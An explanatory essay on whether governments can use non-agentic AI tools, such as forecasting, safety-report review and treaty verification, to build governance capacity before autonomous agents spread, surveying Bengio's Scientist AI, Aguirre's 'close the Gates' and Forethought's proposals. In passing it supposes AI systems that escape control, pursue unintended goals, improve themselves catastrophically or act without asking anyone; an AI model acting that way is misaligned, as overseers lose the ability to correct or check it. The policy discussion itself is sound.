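# Using non-agentic AI to build governance capacity before autonomous agents arrive

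## What governance capacity is and what counts as non-agentic AI

Governance capacity is the ability of public bodies to know what is happening, make decisions, coordinate with others and enforce what they decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains that ability because a few private companies build the most capable systems and release new ones within months of each other. Some researchers and policy writers propose that governments catch up by using non-agentic AI, meaning systems that answer, analyse and predict when an official asks, and leave decisions and actions to people. They argue that if governments learn to use these tools soon enough, they will be better able to cope with AI agents, which pursue goals and take actions on their own, by the time agents can do serious damage.

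Some of the disagreement over this plan is about terms. One person may call a system a tool while another calls it an agent, and "before agents arrive" can mean at least three things, so it helps to define the terms first.

### The parts of governance capacity

*Capacity in regulation*, published in Risk & Regulation, sets out Lodge and Wegrich's 2014 scheme, which divides capacity into four parts: analytical (diagnosing trends and forecasting), delivery (organising regulatory processes), oversight (monitoring and enforcing) and coordination (bringing scattered agencies and interested parties together). AI calls for a slightly different division into information, expertise, decision, coordination and enforcement. This division separates information from expertise, which the 2014 scheme combines as analytical capacity, because a government can have all the documents it wants and still not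 understand them.

Information means knowing who is building what, and where. For example, training a large model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, so a regulator who does not know where the chips are cannot know who can train one.

Officials need expertise to read a safety report, the document in which a developer describes the dangers it tested a new model for, and to judge whether the tests would have caught those dangers. Bank regulators lacked such expertise under the Basel II rules on bank capital. Large international banks disclosed their internal risk models and demonstrated compliance, but regulators could not tell whether the models did what the banks claimed. The consequences came to light only in the financial crisis of 2008, as *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) recounts. Skilled staff are also hard to hire, and *A Framework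 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this to fixed pay scales and slow recruitment. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) judges AI laws partly on whether they set money aside and require technical, ethical and legal expertise.

Decision means choosing what to do with what is known, such as whether to let a company release a model whose test results look bad when the evidence is incomplete and the company wants an answer this week. Decisions also become outdated, since a threshold that a ministry set for last year's models may not flag any of this year's. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) accordingly lists the capacity to adapt alongside the capacities to observe, interpret and influence.

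Coordination means working with other agencies at home and with other states. Agreeing on a rule with another state, such as a shared limit on the size of training runs, is harder. Neither state has much reason to respect the limit without verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

Enforcement means fining a company or making it withdraw a model. Governments have often built the other parts of governance capacity without it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that eleven of the twenty have an AI safety institute or similar body that evaluates models, and none of them has enforcement powers. Of 31 bodies with a mandate specific to AI, four have such powers, and one of the four exists only in a Bill. Laws that name an independent monitor for breaches of their prohibitions give the job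 to a court, a police force or some other body that already existed for another purpose.

An AI tool could help a safety institute test models much faster without changing what happens to a company whose model fails. Tools can plausibly add information and expertise, and they may help with decisions and coordination, but legal powers have to come from a legislature.

### Tools and agents

Non-agentic AI, or tool AI, answers, classifies, predicts or drafts when someone asks, and leaves decisions and actions to people. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction.

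The idea of a software agent is older than language models. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions going back to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 defined an agent as a system that operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to its environment and takes the initiative. Newer definitions emphasize autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define agency as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they grade autonomy on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. A system at level 1 conducts a single automated task, at level 2 a range of them, and at level 5 it performs all tasks without oversight or control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency from autonomy, which is useful for writing rules. Software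 that can move money and delete files has a lot of agency in this sense, but it has little autonomy if it must wait for approval each time.

The difference between a tool and an agent is one of degree, and a single language model can be either. An official might paste the text of a new AI law into a model, ask what the law requires of developers, check parts of the answer against the original and decide what to do. That is non-agentic use. A programmer could also put the same model in a short loop. The program gives the model a goal, such as keeping the ministry's register of AI developers complete, and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out that step, such as opening a company's website or filing a document, then gives the model the result and prompts it again, for as long as needed. The model itself is unchanged, but adding a goal, access to the filing system and permission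 to continue makes an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same route, in which a user repeatedly asks a question-answering system what an agent would do to reach some goal, and outside code executes the answers.

Many arrangements lie in between. The program could wait for a person's approval before each filing, but if that person approves two hundred filings with one click, the ministry effectively has an agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and dependent on the setting, which seems right for government work. For any given system, one needs to know which choices a person still makes. It also follows that a ministry that buys a capable general-purpose tool already has most of what it needs for an agent.

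### Two designs that are meant to stay on the tool side

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another) and affordances (the range of actions open to it). Each comes in degrees. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the available actions to giving probabilities.

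It has two components. A world model proposes theories, in the form of statements about cause and effect, that would explain the observed data. Each theory gets a weight by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term rewards simplicity. It shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, so if two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the weight. The other component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

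P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a regulator asks whether a safety test would miss a certain dangerous capability, and two equally weighted theories put the chance at 90 and 10 percent. The system averages them and outputs 50 percent. An ordinary neural network could settle on either theory and give a confident but wrong answer. Nobody can sum over all possible theories, so a neural network approximates the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods only on specialised problems with short theories.

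The training data also need special treatment, because people lie and flatter in writing. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, gave the example of a job candidate who tells the interviewer "I agree with you". Scientist AI's data would record the fact that the candidate said this, and the system would separately estimate whether the candidate meant it.

The current version comes from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that training never reward the system for what happens in the world after someone uses its predictions. Any agency sits in separate code that people can audit, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a threshold, compared with giving no answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under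 their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. The step that sorts claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements so far, and the proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. The design guards against goals that arise inside the model without anyone intending them, so the ministry programmer's loop would still work unless a guardrail blocked it.

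Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, identifies artificial general intelligence with the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high capability in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025). He defines Tool AI as AI without that combination. The web version of the essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable, playing Go at a superhuman level, but does nothing else. Systems with two of the features are more useful and riskier, and need more effort to manage.

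Aguirre also asks for "meaningful human control". People must stay central to what the system does and make the important decisions. If the system has some autonomy, there must be a guarantee that limits its scope, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He admits in a footnote that the three features are hard to separate. Greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

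Neither design corresponds exactly to non-agentic AI as defined above. The auction bot is Tool AI, but it chooses and takes actions unprompted, so it is a weak agent. A highly general and highly capable Scientist AI would have two of Aguirre's three features and would fall in the zone where he wants great care. Bengio and colleagues list Scientist AI's primary uses as helping scientists, checking the actions of agents, and research on safer AI, so using it in government would extend their idea.

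### The argument, step by step

The plan rests on four claims.

1. Capable AI tools come before highly autonomous agents are in wide use, or governments and developers can make them come first.
2. Such tools make public bodies better at governing AI.
3. Governments adopt the tools.
4. The gain in governance capacity arrives before dangerous agents do.

If all four hold, governments that adopt AI tools will be better able to govern agents. If any of them fails, the conclusion loses its support, although the failure may be only partial. For example, a government might adopt tools for forecasting but not for enforcement, and still benefit.

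The next two sections give the cases for and against the plan, which both concern the order in which tools and agents arrive (step 1). The four after that cover how useful the tools are (step 2) for drafting regulation, for compute monitoring and treaty verification, for forecasting, and for public consultation. Adoption (step 3) and the race between governance capacity and agents (step 4) each have a section.

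Step 2 is somewhat plausible even before considering the evidence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues by analogy that a government could hardly govern the internet without using it, and that the same should hold for a technology that does cognitive work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more specifically that regulators need to forecast, evaluate and monitor, and that automated evaluations could hold down the cost if they are good enough. Whether they are good enough is an empirical question that the analogy doesn't settle.

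### What "before" can mean

Many companies already use AI agents. PYMNTS found in a November 2026 study that 89 percent of large US companies use agentic AI. *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 79 percent of respondents to a survey by the services firm Genpact had agents in production, though only 20 percent used them broadly and consistently. *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of large organisations are scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The surveys asked different questions, which explains much of the spread, and several of these firms sell AI services, but all three found substantial use. Most companies in the PYMNTS study would still restrict what agents can do. There, 78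 percent would limit them to reading company directories, and 20 percent would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently.

How much this hurts the plan depends on which "before" its supporters mean.

The pre-agent period is the time, past or deliberately created, in which capable AI tools exist but highly autonomous agents are not in wide use. One reading is that this period has already ended, having run from the first capable chatbots until about 2025. The question is then what governments did with it. The end date is disputable because it depends on what counts as "highly" autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so a reader who requires full autonomy could say the period is still running.

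Proponents may instead mean a period that governments create by holding agents back, as in Aguirre's call to "close the Gates". The Gates would shut out only systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, so today's office agents could stay in use. But keeping the Gates shut would itself require information about chips, verification between states and enforcement powers, which make up a good part of the capacity that the non-agentic tools are supposed to supply. This approach therefore depends on governments already having enough capacity to hold agents back while they build the rest.

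Or they may mean the order in which capabilities arrive, regardless of dates. On this reading, AI becomes good at reading safety reports or forecasting before it becomes good at long, dangerous undertakings on its own. Bengio's talk of April 2025 gives this some support. He said that the widest remaining gap between the best models and people was in planning, especially over long tasks. But he also showed measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually half. The time horizon had been doubling every seven months, so any lead the tools had was already at risk. The ministry's loop is another reason to doubt that such a lead would last. When the same model serves as both tool and agent, whoever writes the loop can use each improvement in the tool,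 so governments can count on a lead only in tasks where answering well is much easier than acting well.

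## The case for using AI tools to strengthen governments first

People who want governments to strengthen themselves with AI tools disagree about what should happen to agents in the meantime. Anthony Aguirre wants governments to block highly autonomous general systems and to use tools to repair public institutions while the block holds. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the research organisation Forethought, want to identify the AI applications most likely to reduce risk and get them working sooner than the market would, without waiting for a block.

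Aguirre therefore wants governments to create a pre-agent period deliberately, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to change the order in which capabilities arrive. Neither proposal depends on what governments did before 2025, so the spread of office agents since then doesn't refute them, though it leaves less time to carry them out.

### Aguirre's version: close the Gates and use the time

Aguirre's premise is that nobody could control a system that matches or exceeds top human experts in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Companies are heading there anyway, because automating human work could win them a large part of the world's economic output, which he puts at $100 trillion a year. Governments go along because they fear that a rival will get there first. He wants governments to draw one line for everyone, and Aguirre proposes four measures for doing it:

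1. Accounting for compute. Developers report, in a standard way, the compute they use to train and run models, and technical methods let others check the figures.
2. Caps on compute. A cap on training limits how capable a model can become, and a cap on operation limits how fast it can work. Governments write the caps into law, and security features in the chips help to enforce them.
3. Liability. Developers of systems that combine the three features pay for any harm, whether or not they were careless. Developers of more limited and controllable systems get a safe harbour, meaning protection from that strict rule.
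4. Rules in tiers. Developers of the most dangerous systems must give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before they build or release them. Weaker or more specialised systems face lighter oversight.

He thinks this is practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments can check and enforce the limits through those companies. Governments could begin with oversight and liability at home and work towards international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

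Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* came out in May 2026. It builds on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in which a coalition that met in New Orleans in January rejected what it called a "race to replace" people. The series' launch text, which a signatory of the declaration reposted on the blog Donline (2026), again lists compute governance and tiered assurance, but it puts first an "autonomy-responsibility framework" meant to make controllable tools a better business than autonomous agents. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre also argued for limits on who can access AI systems and for guardrails outside the model. The attention to liability and market incentives suits 2026 better than caps alone would, because liability rules can also reach agents that companies already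 sell, while training caps mostly affect models that nobody has built yet.

With the Gates closed, Aguirre wants people to use AI tools to strengthen institutions. He describes governments as slow, often captured by special interests and increasingly distrusted. He traces much of this weakness to how people outside government establish shared facts, act together and argue, all of which AI has so far made worse. The chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human makes three suggestions for reversing this.

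One tool is software that traces information from raw data through analysis to the conclusion, using cryptography to show that nobody has altered it. A minister who reads that a model passed its safety tests could then follow the claim back to the test logs. Another would help with problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, where acting first puts a party at a disadvantage. AI could model each party's incentives, look for a solution that leaves nearly everyone better off, and support the commitments needed to carry it out. The last would support public discussion. Aguirre imagines people using a system that gathers the views of millions of residents to "talk to a city", and he thinks AI could mediate disputes between large groups. He thinks the AI of early 2025 could already support this kind of discussion, but he doesn't expect markets to produce the tools.

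He therefore suggests that the United States fund something like the Apollo programme for controllable systems instead of a national race to build general AI. It would pay for security mechanisms on chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has a given feature such as a working off-switch, and AI tools that rewrite existing software so that people can prove it secure. Several of these products would help enforce the caps, so the programme would build governance capacity as well as tools.

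Aguirre argues that people would lose little by waiting. Narrow systems already do much of what people want from AI, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He concedes that cures for diseases will take longer. But if general AI has benefits that tools can't supply, people can still get them later, once they know how to build such systems safely, while a mistake made in a hurry might be permanent. He would open the Gates to stronger and more independent systems only after people have "the scientific understanding and governance capacity to do so safely".

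*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026, objects that holding AI back may deny people the tools they need against other dangers. The same AI that could design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against all such viruses. Aguirre can reply that his Gates would allow specialised biology systems, but that reply works only if such systems are enough to develop the vaccine. Nobody knows yet whether they are, or whether the vaccine would take an AI scientist that works by itself across many fields.

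He thinks people can probably manage the tools themselves "if there is will and coordination to do so", but only as long as the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, as METR's measurements then suggested, the best systems of November 2026 could handle tasks about seven times as long. He also expects that a capable tool could give a malicious person the equivalent of a hired team of chemists, and he wants strong restrictions on what developers release to the public. Regulators would have to enforce those restrictions, so the tools meant to help them would also give them more work.

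### Forethought's version: speed up chosen applications

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that rapid AI progress is the greatest source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, but that it also produces tools that could reduce that risk. They recommend differential AI development, which means speeding up risk-reducing uses of AI relative to risk-creating ones. They look for applications at three stages of dealing with a danger: seeing it, agreeing what to do, and doing it.

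The first-stage applications are epistemic, which means they help people know things. Forecasting systems could warn of new technologies and their consequences. If rival governments trusted the same system because of its record, it could also bring their expectations closer together and leave them less to argue about. Fact-checking systems could help people decide which claims to rely on, including claims from other AI systems. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add AI for philosophy, since a society can know all the relevant facts and still make a terrible moral mistake.

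Coordination applications are meant to help parties who would all gain from an agreement but can't reach one or don't trust each other to keep it. An automated negotiator could consider far more terms than diplomats have time for and process each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. AI could improve verification by analysing monitoring data or acting as an arms inspector that doesn't leak what it sees. "Structured transparency" would similarly allow monitoring of private activity to reveal that someone is building a weapon without exposing the rest of what they do.

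The remaining applications address particular dangers directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's examples are automated research on AI safety, better information security to prevent the theft of powerful models, and screening for viruses that could cause a pandemic. These mostly reduce the work governments have to do, whereas the epistemic and coordination tools help public bodies do that work better.

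People can speed up an application in four ways. Suppose a safety institute wants a tool that reads a developer's safety report and points out dangers the tests could have missed.

- Data and evaluation. The institute collects old reports on which experts have marked the gaps, and sets up a scoring scheme. Developers can train systems on the examples, and the score gives them a target.
- Scaffolding, which is software around a model that makes it better at a task. Here it might split the report into separate claims, find the test behind each and ask the model to check them one at a time. The next model may not need this help, but the institute has had a better tool in the meantime.
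- Compute allocation. As AI takes over more research and development, the applications that get the most chips will improve fastest. The institute's supporters would try to persuade AI companies or governments to reserve some chips for this tool.
- Barriers that have nothing to do with AI. Officials need an interface that they can use and a reason to trust it. Companies may refuse to submit confidential reports until the institute can protect them.

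The institute could begin all of this before any model is good enough, so the tool would be ready soon after one appeared.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people are unlikely to bring any application forward by decades, because markets will build most valuable ones fairly soon after they become possible. The gain may be a few weeks or months for obviously profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for those that markets neglect. A tool for safety institutes seems to be one of the neglected ones, since there are few such institutes to buy it.

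### Why a few months might matter

Their argument for caring about small gains concerns order. A protective capability does far more good if it arrives before the dangerous capability that it guards against. One can write the condition down. Let F stand for the date on which a capability becomes technically usable and L for the delay before anyone puts it to real use. With p for the protective capability and d for the dangerous one, protection comes first if:

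F_p + L_p < F_d + L_d

Suppose a tool for reading safety reports becomes usable in six months and the safety institute needs another 18 to adopt it, so that it is working in month 24. A dangerous kind of agent becomes possible in month 18 and somebody deploys it in month 21, three months before the tool is working. If the institute's supporters cut four months from developing or adopting the tool, it will be working in month 20, a month before the agent is deployed. If the agent becomes possible sooner and somebody deploys it in month 12, saving four months is still worthwhile, but it only shortens the unprotected period from twelve months to eight.

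Speed also matters because a short delay can mean a large difference in capability when AI is improving quickly. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months, agents six months ahead of the public tools can handle tasks about 80 percent longer than those the tools were designed for.

Data, scaffolding and compute bring F_p forward, and work on the other barriers shortens L_p, but none of them changes the dates for the dangerous capability. The argument could fail if one new model makes both capabilities possible on the same day. F_p and F_d would then be equal, and the outcome would depend on whether the public body adopts its tool faster than somebody deploys the agent, which a criminal can do without a procurement process. Better AI research would not fix this, so a government that hopes to get its protective tools in place first has to work mostly on its own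 delays. Forethought discusses this adoption gap in a separate essay.

The effort might also be wasted, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes how. Market investment may already have filled the best opportunities, or companies may cut their own spending on an application when a charity starts paying for it. Falling costs could let anyone reproduce the work later for very little money. A change of method could make it useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market may take a year or two to catch up, and that this delay can matter if the dangerous period is short. They advise choosing applications with weak commercial demand, planning for the near future, and preferring good datasets to scaffolding that fits only one model.

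For a public body, this means looking for tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of AI, then putting them into standard templates and keeping examples of good work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also encourage people to join institutions with important functions, such as democratic oversight, and help them automate. In 2025 they thought perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on applications like these.

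### Acting alone and needing everyone

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up technologies to slowing them down because one group can speed up a technology by itself, while preventing a breakthrough requires stopping everyone who might make it. In a market with large rewards, a developer who drops out leaves an opening for another. They also think that speeding up is friendlier. Many people are trying to build useful things, and delaying them does real harm, so a campaign for delay makes opponents, while hardly anyone objects to better pandemic screening.

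Forethought considers slowing down dangerous developments worthwhile, but rates it as less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective ones.

This argument is strongest for building tools. A charity can start assembling a dataset for treaty verification now, without asking anyone. But applications that help states coordinate still need some consensus when they are used. Verification works only if the states concerned allow their chips or data centres to be examined, and a negotiation tool needs at least two parties willing to rely on it. Even compute allocation requires persuading the companies that own the chips. The argument holds almost fully for applications that one agency can use alone, such as forecasting.

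### Forethought's own warnings

Better coordination can serve bad purposes. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power at everyone else's expense. A government might buy a system to coordinate its agencies and find that a few officials now control all of them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry more about tools for making binding commitments. Groups might race to make credible threats to extort their opponents, or humanity might lock in a choice that it is not yet wise enough to make. For example, if a treaty that AI enforces automatically had the wrong terms, the automatic enforcement that makes it trustworthy would also make it hard to change. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not solve these problems, which give public bodies a reason to start with tools that inform officials and to be slow to adopt any that bind them.

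Another worry is that work on helpful applications might speed up AI in general and bring dangerous systems closer. An application far from the core of AI research, such as a negotiation tool, could speed AI up by adding to the hype and attracting investment, but it could also slow AI down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. In the appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small. For applications that might move the timeline noticeably, they would compare the benefit of having the application earlier with the benefit of the extra time that society would have without it.

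This is a sensible way to frame the choice, but it includes no numbers, and the comparison is hardest for one of the applications they consider most valuable, automating AI safety research. Automation could determine whether safety techniques keep up, but it is also the clearest case of spillover, because a system that can do safety research has many of the skills needed for other AI research. Most tools for public administration don't have this problem. A system that summarises consultation responses doesn't help anyone build a stronger model, so the objection is weak against the governance-capacity part of the scheme.

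### What success might look like in 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways* in August 2025. It describes how things might go well in two scenarios for 2035, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing experts and revised in response to comments. In the Tool AI scenario, advanced and often narrow systems speed up progress while people keep making the judgments. The other scenario follows d/acc, a programme of decentralised, democratic and defensive technology. Aguirre and Cotton-Barratt contributed to the Tool AI scenario, although Foresight says contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

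For the Tool AI future to happen, several conditions have to hold.

- Developers choose to scale up tools and hold back on general and agentic systems.
- Tools deliver many of the benefits that people expect from artificial general intelligence.
- The tools remain controllable as they improve, and people don't hand their judgment over to them.
- The gains reach people whose wages fall. The scenario includes national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.
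- Institutions use the time to prepare for stronger AI.

The first condition was in doubt by late 2026, when many companies were already using agents. It can still come true in a weaker form if governments stop only the most autonomous and capable systems, as Aguirre wants. The second is the most plausible, at least for science, where narrow systems such as AlphaFold have already achieved a lot. The fourth and fifth need capable governments from the start. Foresight Institute presents both futures as starting points for criticism, not predictions, so they show what a tool-based world would require but not that it is likely.

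Nearly all of the experts Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader commenting on the Foresight Institute's launch post found this surprising, because only one of 39 votes in a survey he had run on the same forum went to banning AI agents. A member of the project team replied that interviewees had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim stage, which would keep open the option of building general AI later, once society had absorbed the tools and set up better ways to handle what comes next. Like Aguirre, these experts were endorsing a delay with a purpose.

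### Forethought's tools do not have to be non-agentic

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt never ask that their applications leave decisions to people. They sort applications by whether they reduce risk, and some would reduce it by acting. Forethought allows that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty. Most of the applications can take either form:

| Application | As a non-agentic tool | As an agent |
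|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and fact-checking | Gives an official a probability or a source | Has little need to act |
| Negotiation | Suggests terms that both sides might accept | Bargains and accepts terms for a government |
| Treaty verification | Flags odd readings for an inspector | Inspects sites or imposes penalties |
| AI safety research | Suggests experiments and checks proofs | Runs long research projects by itself |
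| Information security | Points out flaws in code | Repairs and defends networks unprompted |
| Pandemic screening | Flags a suspicious order for genetic material | Refuses the order without asking anyone |

A government that wanted the full scheme would end up using agents to protect itself from agents. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt can accept this because they care about the balance of risk, not whether a system counts as an agent. In the appendices, they suggest favouring agents made by putting scaffolding around a language model over agents trained end to end on results, because scaffolded agents tend to be more transparent, which lets people use more safety techniques.

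This answer is consistent, but it gives up the main attraction of non-agentic AI, which is that a person can catch the system's mistakes before they have consequences. A public body that wants to keep that protection can still choose the middle column of the table. It would gain information, expertise and some help in coordinating, but it would lose large-scale automated safety research, which is one of the strongest reasons for caring about Forethought's plan. The case for tools in government overlaps a good deal with the case for AI applications that reduce existential risk, but evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

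### A halt needs capacity before the tools can supply it

Aguirre's version is circular because, to close the Gates, governments would need much of the governance capacity they are meant to build while the Gates are closed. If they already had all of that capacity, they would need the plan less.

Even people who favour slowing AI down don't know how to do some of the work involved. In December 2026, thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* discussed the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep control of AI by having aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Even that, thezvi noted, would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak knew no good way to set or implement one. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an idea of how much an international halt would require. Under its proposed deal between the United States and China, each country's auditors would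 check the other's data centres and chip factories until the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites it could audit. Governments would have to build this auditing system before the halt began.

Aguirre has some good replies. Governments don't need full capacity at the start, because they can begin with oversight and liability and add the rest later. Courts can hear claims for damages without a new inspectorate, which matters because few AI-specific bodies have enforcement powers. The chip industry is also concentrated, and watching a few manufacturers takes far fewer people than watching every developer. That helps most with new chips, since those already sold take more work to find. Damages awarded after the kind of accident Aguirre fears would also come too late.

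A small amount of capacity could therefore give governments a little time, which they could use to build more capacity with the tools. This works only if the first steps slow agents down enough to outweigh the effort they require from governments. Liability might do that if it makes insurers and company lawyers nervous enough, but nobody has tried it at this scale.

Aguirre himself says that the missing ingredient is political and social will, which he expected to come from people realising what companies are building. There are signs that this will is growing. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 650 leaders and advocates in Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Late that year, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari had called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence,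 after Meta's chief AI officer warned that "superintelligence is arriving". Shortly before her call, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given Congress "maybe a year" to act. These are only demands, and a halt would need laws and then agreements with other countries.

The two versions could complement each other here. Forethought's approach lets a charity or a single government build verification tools, one of the things Aguirre's Gates lack, before anyone has agreed to a treaty. If the tools existed and worked, a cautious government would have to take less on trust in agreeing to a halt. But closing the Gates across borders would still require rival governments to let each other's auditors into their data centres, and unilateral work can't secure that permission.

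## The case against relying on this plan

Critics of the plan doubt that rival governments would let each other's auditors in, however good the tools were. They also argue that public bodies adopt software too slowly, that companies and presidents will gain more from AI than regulators will, and that officials will come to depend on the firms they regulate. Several of these critics want governments to use AI but object to counting on it to fix governance.

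### Governments that don't want to be bound

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, doubts that technology can replace political consent. Calls for a treaty on AI and biological weapons grew in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis (2026) responded in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* with three conditions for an agreement. First, the parties must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Second, they must agree that they need to act. China seems to believe that it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Lewis finds Russia's thinking unclear. Third, the talks must stay small, because each extra participant makes agreement harder, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to join.

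An AI tool might help with the first condition by making a danger easier to see, but it can do little about the other two. Lewis writes that technical guardrails still need every party's consent, and that without it, checking for biological weapons from a distance is difficult. The equipment that brews beer can also make weapons, so governments once considered restricting breweries. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to tie it to weapons production. A better image classifier wouldn't necessarily have prevented that mistake, because it can't replace an inspector inside the building.

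Lewis also warns that a state may negotiate to hold back its rival. In talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. AI could help a state find such thresholds faster. Lewis would rather supplement existing agreements, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, than start a new one.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the US National Security Council under President Biden, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of arms control. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that both countries care about reducing AI risks, but care more about leading in AI. He knows of no case in which a leading state gave up its overall advantage in such a critical technology, or a trailing state accepted limits on it before deciding that it had lost the race. Under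 the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country couldn't afford to go on competing. McGuire puts American AI companies six months to a year ahead, and thinks China still believes it can overtake them. If he is right, a clearer view of the dangers won't persuade China to sign a deal unless it first decides that it can't win the race.

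The summit of September 2026 fits this view. Just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, CEPA's Kevin Allison predicted in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) that it would produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. His reasons were that the two governments define risk differently and that Beijing cares most about protecting the Party. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither includes enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Writing a more ambitious plan was comparatively easy. For *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill used the AI model Astra to draft one with quarterly meetings and permanent working groups, though he was sceptical that the politics would allow it.

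Critics also think that the United States lacks strict AI safety laws because politicians don't want to pass them, and that people already know enough to write decent ones. They thought California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, was competently drafted, but the governor vetoed it.

Supporters of the plan can reply that evidence helps to change political will. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, report that the US administration began considering a government review of new models before release, apparently because of security fears about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Emily Otto, a CEPA fellow who is more hopeful than Allison, thinks either country would try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction, so both have an interest in keeping control. Openings for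 agreement can also come suddenly, as Fluegel (2025) saw for biological weapons talks in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, and governments that already know how to check an agreement could make better use of them. The Mythos case only partly supports this reply, because although officials reacted to a new danger, nothing suggests that they needed an analytical tool to notice it.

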